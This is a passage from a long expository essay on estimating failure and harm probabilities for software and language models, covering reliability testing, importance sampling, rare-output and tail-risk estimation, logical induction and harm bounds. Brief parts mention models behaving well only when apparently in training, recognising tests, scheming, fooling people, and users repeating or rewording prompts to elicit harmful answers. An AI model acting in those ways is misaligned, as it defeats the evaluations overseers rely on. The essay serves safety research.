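The figure of 460,000 also appears in IEC 61508-7, part of an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, as the length of the failure-free record that software needs for the strictest of four safety levels. That level covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and 460,000 is enough for the lower limit. Ladkin and Littlewood get 46,000 because they require only a probability below 1 in 10,000.

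The 99% describes the test, not the program. A program with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 demands would pass a test of 460,000 demands 1% of the time. Concluding that a particular program is 99% likely to be good enough also requires an assumption about how common good and bad programs were before testing.

Tests of this length are feasible for modest claims. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has about 100,000 lines of code. Its builders originally wanted it to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the licensing tests were intensive but didn't represent the demands the system would meet in operation. Experts agreed that the evidence supported a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough for the plant. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the scale of 46,000 demands.

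The target for aircraft flight control is one failure in a billion hours, for which the formula requires 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one machine. Littlewood also gives a more pessimistic rule of thumb from his work with Lorenzo Strigini. After a system has run for some number of hours without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run as long again without failing.

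Repairs add to the testing required, because fixing one fault may introduce another. Littlewood's cautious policy is therefore to treat a repaired program as new and start counting again. Under this policy, a developer who updates a language model every month would have to fit the whole test into that month.

### Counters, leap days and hidden features

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the formula rarely applies to real software. They accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but they use a series of examples to dispute the assumption that the probability of success is the same on every run.

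One program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the first 65,535 runs succeed, but the next resets the counter to 0 and the program gives a wrong answer. After those 65,535 successful runs, the formula gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 in 14,000, even though the next run is certain to fail.

Another program can't handle 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. An engineer who applied the formula at the end of 28 February would have been 99% confident that the probability of a failure in the next 24 hours was at most 0.3%.

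A third kind of program has features that its users don't know about. Microsoft's Excel 97 contains a flight simulator that a user opens with an elaborate series of keystrokes and mouse clicks. If someone sets off such a feature by accident, the software stops doing its job. An attacker can hide a trigger in the same way, and years of normal operation would not reveal it.

Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours from many machines. A million copies that each run for one hour produce a million hours of experience, but that doesn't show that any copy will run for two hours without failing. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, in which software from Ariane 4 ran under slightly different conditions, with catastrophic results.

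They concede that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory, such as one that keeps a door locked while a machine is running. For most other software, they think a long record without failures makes people too confident.

### What the defenders require

Ladkin and Littlewood had set out strict conditions for using the formula seven years earlier. The program must be *effectively stateless*, meaning that nothing left over from earlier runs affects the result. Every failure must be detected, with no false alarms. The operational profile must be identical to the one in the record; very similar is not enough. Each of Daniels and Tudor's main examples breaks one of these conditions.

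| Example | What goes wrong | What a valid test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Counter that overflows | The program remembers earlier runs | A reset before every run, in tests and in use |
| Leap day | The date is an input, and 29 February is missing from the record | Dates of every kind that will occur in use |
| Hidden feature | The record lacks the input that opens it | The same share of such inputs as in use |
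| A million one-hour runs | The trials are shorter than real runs | Whole runs, from start-up to reset, as single trials |

The two sides therefore agree more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Daniels and Tudor credit the example of hidden features to a later version of Ladkin and Littlewood's paper, which includes similar cases. In one, a developer assured assessors that some software didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

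Ladkin and Littlewood are also sceptical about long service records. They imagine a client who has a record of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a critical product. One trial would be all the inputs the system received between start-up and shut-down, including their relative timing, and such a sequence is very unlikely to recur. They can't see how the client could show that future inputs will follow the same distribution. They also report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to use as a seed, so even a restart doesn't return it to a defined state. An engineer could treat the leftover memory as one more input, but she would then need a distribution for it.

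The demand for an identical profile is nearly right, as a short calculation shows. Suppose two profiles never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any group of inputs. Then the failure probabilities under them can differ by as much as δ, but no more. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that opens on a special combination of inputs. If that combination never appears in the record but turns up once in 1,000 demands in a new product, the two profiles are 99.9% the same. The failure probability can still rise from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires a profile that is accurate to about 1 in 100,000, and checking that takes a great deal of data about use.

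In 2024, Ladkin and colleagues responded to the more general view that deterministic software can't have a failure rate, arguing that it confuses being determined with being predictable. In one of their examples, a program starts with a number, applies a chaotic formula over and over, and then outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether the result is below 0.5. Every step is fixed, but no one can practically predict the output. This is a good reply to the claim that determinism alone rules out statistics, but it doesn't apply to the counter, because anyone who reads the counter's code can predict exactly which run will fail.

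But even the counter has a failure rate. Over many cycles it fails once in 65,536 runs, and an inspector who arrives at a random moment is right to assign that probability to a failure on the next run. Testers can't infer this rate from a failure-free record, because the runs aren't independent. If they set the counter to a random value before each trial, they should see about seven failures in 460,000 trials. Daniels and Tudor's examples therefore challenge the way engineers estimate failure rates more than the idea that such rates exist.

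### Certifying software without a number

Aviation regulators agree in practice with Daniels and Tudor. DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, sorts programs into levels according to how carefully developers must build and check them. It warns that a level does not imply a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from the development process, because the results of those methods don't deserve confidence.

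Daniels and Tudor think the record supports this policy. In nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements under DO-178C or its predecessor. The accidents in which software played a part came from bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, the flight-control software did what its specification said. They recommend better requirements and formal proofs that programs meet them. (Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs.)

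Littlewood criticised DO-178C's predecessor in 2000. He wrote that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but that there is no evidence it is sufficient, and that a proof is only as good as the specification. The defence of DO-178C itself relies on a clean service record of thirty years of flights without a certain kind of accident. Relying on that record for the next aircraft means assuming that future software and flying will resemble the past.

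Nuclear regulators want numerical estimates of software reliability, but they have no agreed way of getting them. A review of 52 documents for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded that no single method is enough to estimate it accurately. Analysts often use a cautious figure for software and best estimates for everything else, which can overstate software's share of a plant's risk.

### Crash rates from driving simulators

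Driving in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. By the formula, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Simulated miles are much cheaper, and a simulator can produce dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road.

Suppose that in one street encounter in 1,000, a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van, and that the delivery robot hits 2% of these pedestrians. If an engineer simulates 10,000 encounters in their natural proportions, only about 10 involve a runner, and she will probably see no collisions with one. She can instead make half of the encounters involve a runner. She should then see about 100 such collisions among the 5,000 runners. Because she has made runners 500 times as common as they really are, each collision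 counts as only 1/500 of a collision:

100 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000 encounters, the same as 0.001 × 0.02. This method, called *importance sampling*, gives the right answer on average for any choice of proportions, as long as the engineer weights the results correctly and leaves out nothing that can cause harm.

The weights come from the real street, so the result depends on the operational profile. If a school opens nearby and runners become ten times as common, the rate of these collisions also rises tenfold. The 2% is also uncertain, because it depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces brakes, sensors and running children.

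### Rare outputs under a defined distribution

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoid the problem of the profile by defining one exactly. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the highest-scoring token, which requires no seed, so all the probability came from the input. Each input was a string of random tokens from one of eight distributions. Some strings were hexadecimal digits, some were Spanish words, and some began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in capital letters. They estimated the probability that the model's next token would be one particular token.

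Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would have a more than 99% chance of missing an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that push the model towards the target token, sample those more often, and weight the results to correct for this, as with the runners. A third method records the numbers in the model's last layer for many inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. All three methods beat ordinary sampling, and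 importance sampling did best.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in the third method because search sometimes can't work. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-examined the same models and distributions and found the ranking less secure. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no triggering input and estimated a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, the third method mainly erred by overestimating, especially for the rarest events.

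Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each reached by one in ten of the samples that reached the stage before, a rate that is easy to measure. The method was less biased than the older ones, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it scored best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimates scored best. A safety case would usually have reason to prefer the second scoring rule.

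These experiments show that a harm probability for a deterministic model can be well defined but hard to calculate. The inputs were strings of independent random tokens, which real users don't write, so the results don't measure the probability of harm in real use. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this limitation, and also that the dangers people worry about involve long texts or actions rather than single tokens.

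### One prompt, many answers

Other researchers fix the prompt and let the sampler vary. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage, with several versions of the problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) holds the input fixed but acknowledges that risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

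In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without using jailbreaks. They compared a single answer, generated by always taking the top-scoring token, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. They used another model to classify which answers were harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
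|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends on the judge almost never being wrong. If it mislabelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge makes fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition about false alarms applies here too, and it gets harder to meet as the harm gets rarer.

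Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 answers per question by making an unsafe version of the model. They add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also report that innocent rewording of a question can change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability of harm in deployment.

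### Forecasting from thousands of queries to many more

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues combine the two sources of variation. Each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will contain worse queries than a small test did. They found that the highest probabilities grow regularly as the number of queries increases, so one can extend the trend from a small test to larger deployments.

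Q(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. In Jones and colleagues' method, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability in a test is 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the highest probability should be about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and about 2% among 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

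They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, all written by a language model. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole set. In a safety case, a factor of ten can separate an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one, but such a forecast is still much better than a test that shows no failures and gives no warning.

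Harm can also become likely over many queries even if each one is unlikely to elicit it. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues replaced these stand-ins with their own estimates for whole answers, and report that the same kind of extrapolation predicts both average and worst-case harm on new queries. In both papers the new queries resemble the old ones. Jones and colleagues say that they studied changes in the number of queries but not in the kind, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

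### When the inputs don't stay the same

If the operating profile changes by no more than a known limit, the harm probability can still be bounded. When no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test distribution, the harm probability in use is at most c times the probability under the test distribution. For example, if a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision on one street, its chance is at most 1 in 10,000 on another street where no situation is more than ten times as common.

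Wu and Hilton suggest using a very broad test distribution to catch a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. This distribution should give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. If inputs are up to a billion times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million in deployment requires a failure rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ on the test distribution. The rarest events in their experiments had a probability of about 1 in a billion.

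Setting a limit is harder when the inputs respond to the system. Suppose a new version of the robot halves the probability of hitting someone who steps in front of it, from 2% to 1%. Pedestrians notice that it usually stops, and three times as many of them step out. Collisions then rise by half, although the new version is better in every situation. An engineer who compared the two versions on the same recorded street would have predicted half as many. The pedestrians' habits may eventually settle, giving the robot a stable collision rate again. No test before deployment could have measured that rate, because the habits didn't exist yet.

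Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a model in use, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far to measure how close it is to a failure. This helps with gradual change, since the forecast updates as users' queries change. It helps less when one person finds a prompt that causes the failure and posts it online, because a prompt that nobody had used before may account for thousands of queries the next day.

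The average failure rate hardly matters to someone who is searching for a failure. If a question gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a user who asks it 50,000 times has more than a 99% chance of getting one. Trying different wordings may be quicker. The probability of harm then depends on the user's patience and skill, and it changes whenever the user learns something about the model. A developer cannot rely on doing the same search first. Jones and colleagues note that such searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and still miss others by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. The developer may therefore never learn whether any input leads to harm, even though the answer was determined when the weights were fixed.

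## Probabilities that express ignorance of a fixed fact

Someone who hasn't computed a particular digit of pi is in much the same position as that developer. The 87,653rd digit has a definite value, but they can reasonably give a probability of 1/10 that it is a 7. Everyone who computes the digit correctly gets the same answer, and should then put the probability at 0 or 1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to separate two kinds of uncertainty about a computer's output. Someone who knows the program may not know its input, perhaps because a coin toss decided it, and she can't work out how the coin landed just by thinking. Or she may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the output. This second kind is *logical uncertainty*, and she can reduce it without observing anything new. The engineer who has the delivery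 robot's files and its seed, 40,961, but hasn't run the program is logically uncertain about whether the robot will collide.

### Why standard probability theory has trouble here

One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning applies to "the digit is not a 7", and they must give a 7 a probability of 0. The sensible answer of 1/10 therefore breaks the law in both cases.

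Programs raise the same problem. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a distribution that respects all the laws of logic must give probability one to the actual output of any computation that terminates. Schaffer's argument against deterministic chance relied on an ideal reasoner of this kind, who immediately knows how the robot's run will end.

One could suspend the law until somebody proves that A implies B, but that wouldn't determine a probability in the meantime. An engineer would be as free to give the digit a 90% probability of being a 7 as to give it 10%.

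### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical induction* treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. As trading goes on, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

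Suppose the market price of a share in "this digit is a 7" stays at 15 cents for later and later digits of pi. A trader can sell one share per digit. If about one in ten digits is a 7, she pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 5 cents, and by pacing her sales she can continue without ever risking much. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits better than that frequency does. Once someone computes a particular digit, the price of its share goes to $1 or $0.

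Prices can also become accurate before a slow calculation finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general and each run takes a very long time. Over successive runs, the price of "this run will output 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 well before the runs finish. If a robot controller never collides on any street in an endless, efficiently generated series, the price of "the controller will not collide on this street" would approach $1 in the same way.

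The criterion doesn't determine when that will happen. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants a practical way to estimate a quantity from an understanding of how it arises. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of multiplying the probabilities of two events when they know nothing about how the events are related, and revising the result if they later find a connection.

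Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about 11% of numbers are prime (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000). If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about 1.2% of numbers, giving about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. But a prime x of this size is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Together, all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6 pairs.

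The range contains four pairs, which start at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occurred like independent random events with an average of 1.6, there would be four or more about 7% of the time, so this count is only weak evidence against the estimate. The method makes a more serious error when it predicts about 1.2 pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. The range has none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that their probabilities allow for coincidences but not for the discovery of an argument like this one.

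They apply the method to a question that closely resembles one about harm. SHA-256 is a standard function in cryptography that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input give an output of all zeros? If each output bit behaves like an independent fair coin, a given input has a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ of giving all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so if they also behave independently, the probability that at least one works is

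1 − (1 − 1/2²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The function is fixed, so an input that produces all zeros either exists or doesn't, and the 63% probability describes how much we can tell without checking. If we replace "all zeros" with "collision", the question becomes whether any permitted input makes the robot collide.

A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want it to behave like an average, agree with proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and presume independence unless given a reason not to. They knew of no estimator that does all this. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. For example, if two correlations cancel out, pointing out only one makes the estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an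 estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

### Progress on neural networks

In 2025, ARC turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does, but by deduction from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much computation this could save. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs cause all three, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

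Deductive estimates can look strange because they don't generalise from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The deductive estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because nobody has given a reason to think that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 everywhere, a short explanation of this exists, and that the estimate should change only when somebody provides it. Not generalising from tests makes more sense when the model might recognise that it is being tested.

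The clearest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method passes an approximate description of the input distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

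Those networks were untrained, and the distribution of inputs was known exactly. Training adds structure that an estimator would need information about, and a researcher at ARC acknowledges in an overview that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the objection that an explanation would have to cover a model's scheming, even where the scheming doesn't affect measured performance, without also covering everything else that doesn't affect performance. A contributor who has since returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more reassuring ones.

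### The probability that a program has no faults

"This network never causes harm in its permitted domain" means that no permitted combination of input, seed and starting state belongs to the harm set. Once the weights, the domain and the definition of harm are fixed, the claim is either true or false. If the domain and the length of every run are finite, a large enough computer could check it. If the system can run forever, there may be no proof either way. Logical induction covers this case too, because it allows probabilities above 0 even for claims that are provably unprovable, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains.

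Safety engineers have used the probability of such a fact for years. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note that certifying aircraft software consists largely of examining requirements and code. This doesn't measure how often the software fails, but it can make people more confident that it has no serious faults at all. Let c be the probability that a program is free of such faults, and q the probability that a faulty program fails on a given demand. The probability of failure on a random demand is then (1 − c)q, and the probability of surviving n independent demands is

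c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

This never falls below c, however large n is. Suppose c is 99% and q is 1 in 100,000, so that the probability of failure on one flight is 1 in 10 million. If every flight carried that risk independently, a fleet would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100 million flights without a failure. The formula gives a 99% chance. Both calculations use the same single-flight probability, but in the second, nearly all the uncertainty is about one fact, whether the program has a fault.

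Clean flights add some confidence to this. Rushby and colleagues calculate how much they add if q takes the least favourable value. With c at 90% and 1,000 clean flights, their method gives a probability of at least about 93% that the next 10,000 flights will also be clean. The least favourable fault appears about once in 4,000 flights, which is rare enough to be missed in the first 1,000 but common enough to appear in the next 10,000. They suggest that regulators in effect build confidence in stages, first in six months of flights by a few aircraft, then in the next six months of flights by a larger fleet.

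Few people would give a large neural network a high probability of being faultless. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way around this for systems with two parts. In the robot, channel A could be the neural network that steers, and channel B a very simple program that brakes whenever something is within a metre. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. A dangerous failure then has a probability of at most p_A × p_B, for these reasons:

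1. The robot collides only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The worst case is an imperfect B that fails every time A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect on every demand alike, so a demand on which A fails is no more likely to find B imperfect than any other demand.

The last step would not work for two ordinary failure rates, such as those of the robot's camera and laser scanner, because they may both fail in fog. But fog doesn't affect whether a program is perfect.

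Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, though, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the robot has to do, both channels are probably wrong. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through a case in which the assessor gives such a common cause a probability C, and otherwise expects p_A to be P_A and p_B to be P_B. The probability of failure is then

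C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other two at 1 in 1,000 each, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000. C contributes about 91% of this, so better testing of either channel would hardly change the result. The value of C comes from a convention in the British nuclear industry, which doesn't accept claims below that figure.

### Harm bounds under a deterministic theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also combine uncertainty about a fixed fact with a probability of harm. For them, the fixed fact is which theory of the world is true. They want to block an AI system's action whenever it might be too dangerous, which would serve as the verifier in the guaranteed-safe framework. They compute an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. Their theorems assume that

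- there is a list of theories, finite or countably infinite, each of which gives probabilities for all possible observations
- the true theory, which generated the data, is on the list
- the true theory has a prior probability above 0
- the theories have probability densities relative to a common measure, which a deterministic theory satisfies for discrete observations but not, in general, for continuous ones.

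If the observations are also independent draws from one distribution, the system can use a single cautious theory. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the harm probability it predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough.

A different result allows the observations to depend on each other. The user picks a tolerated probability of error, δ. The system ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. α must be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, so with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and δ at 1%, it has to be below 1 in 100,000. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability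 never exceeds the highest harm probability under any of the kept theories, at any time and for any action. This works because misleading data is unlikely to lower the true theory's probability very far. For example, the chance that it ever falls below 1% of its prior is at most 1%.

Suppose the true theory is deterministic, the system knows the full state and the proposed action, and the theory classifies every state as harmful or harmless. The action then leads to exactly one next state, so the true harm probability is 0 or 1. If a valid upper bound on this probability is below 1, the probability must be 0. A valid bound of 90% therefore guarantees that the action is harmless, just as a valid bound of one in a million does. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the bound is valid. By the theorem, the probability that it is invalid is at most δ.

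If all the theories the system keeps are also deterministic, the bound can only be 0 or 1, and the system blocks an action whenever one of them predicts harm. Averaging the theories instead might give one in a million, but that number would just be the total probability of the theories that predict harm, which is a credence about which theory is true.

The meaning of δ also changes. It limits how often the data will be misleading when the true theory generates them. A true theory that leaves the starting states open allows different data sets, some of which may mislead. But if the true theory determines every observation, it gives the actual data a probability of 1, which no other theory can exceed. Its posterior probability then never falls below its prior, so the system always keeps it. In that case the bound can fail only if an assumption is false, for instance because the true theory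 isn't on the list, and δ doesn't include that risk.

The true probability can again lie between 0 and 1 if it is conditioned on only a partial description of the state. If the system sees the street but not the robot's seed, and all 65,536 seeds are equally likely under the true theory, then at the start the true probability of a collision is again 0.2%. A bound of 0.5% then gives different information from a bound of 90%.

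Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a small game with random rewards, in which the true harm probability does lie between 0 and 1. An agent chooses among ten actions, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally probable at first. With a very small α, the system blocked almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories.

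### A million copies

Suppose a company releases a million copies of a network, and each copy has a one in a million probability of causing serious harm during the year. If the copies meet different conditions and fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose instead that every copy's behaviour depends on one unknown fact, such as whether the network mishandles a situation that all of them will meet. Then either they all fail or none does, and the probability of any failure stays at one in a million. In an intermediate case, the network might have a 1 in 1,000 probability of containing a fault that would give each copy a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing.

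| | Independent failures | Possible fault in all copies | One fact decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for a single copy | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Typical number if any copy fails | 1 to 3 | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

An insurer has reason to care which column applies, though a customer who owns one copy does not. If the insurer can pay ten claims, independent failures will exceed that number about once in 100 million years of such business, whereas one deciding fact will ruin it with probability 1 in a million, and a possible fault with probability 1 in 1,000. A government that could cope with a few accidents but not with a million on the same day should also want to know more than the expected number of accidents.

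The columns also require different precautions. A clean run of one copy reveals almost nothing about the others when failures are independent. But if one fact determines whether all the copies fail, a single test of the right situation shows what every copy will do, so releasing a few copies first is very valuable. An early release doesn't help if the situation is a future date, such as a leap day that stops a program after years without a fault.

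Copies of a real network will rarely fit either extreme, because they share any fault but have different users and surroundings. A safety case that gives only "one in a million per copy" leaves out how much of the risk the copies share.

### Better and worse numbers for a fixed fact

Even if a probability expresses only ignorance, it can be more or less accurate. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 10% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 10% are true. Someone who gives a probability of 10% to each late digit of pi being a 7 will pass this test, and someone who gives 30% will fail it, although every digit is fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical induction. If the method gives probabilities close to 80% to infinitely many claims in an efficiently generated sequence, and the share of those claims that are true converges, it converges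 to a value close to 80%.

Assessors of software can have a similar standard. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met the same requirements would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw, or checking how many such systems have never failed in use. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* likewise draws on experience with similar earlier systems. Two assessors with the same records can then argue about more than their hunches, and one may be ignoring evidence that the other considers.

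The objection is that a safety case concerns one network, while calibration is a property of many forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in which a billion in a row depend on whether the same digit of pi is even. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each of these claims a probability of 50%. Since the claims are either all true or all false, her forecasts will look badly calibrated even though each probability was right. A million copies of one network with a shared fault likewise count as one case when checking the forecast.

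Very small probabilities are especially hard to check this way. By the formula for clean trials, supporting a probability of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million different networks, all faultless, and an assessor would still have to argue that the next one resembles them. Logical induction doesn't help with a single case either. Its criterion still holds after any finite number of prices are changed, so it permits any probability for one particular claim on one particular day.

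A cautious estimate can still be controversial. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses a case in which the most pessimistic assumptions give a program zero probability of handling its future demands correctly, even though it has handled most of its past ones correctly.

The best answer to the objection is that people can justify small probabilities without counting that many cases. For example, the probability that six given digits far into pi are all 7s can be put at one in a million because 7 has been found to appear about one time in ten and the digits are assumed to be unrelated. An engineer might likewise combine moderate, well-supported probabilities for the parts of a network into a very small probability for the whole.

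But that requires the parts to fail independently. There is less reason to expect this of a trained network than of pi, whose digits nobody has optimised. As the overview from ARC points out, training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them.
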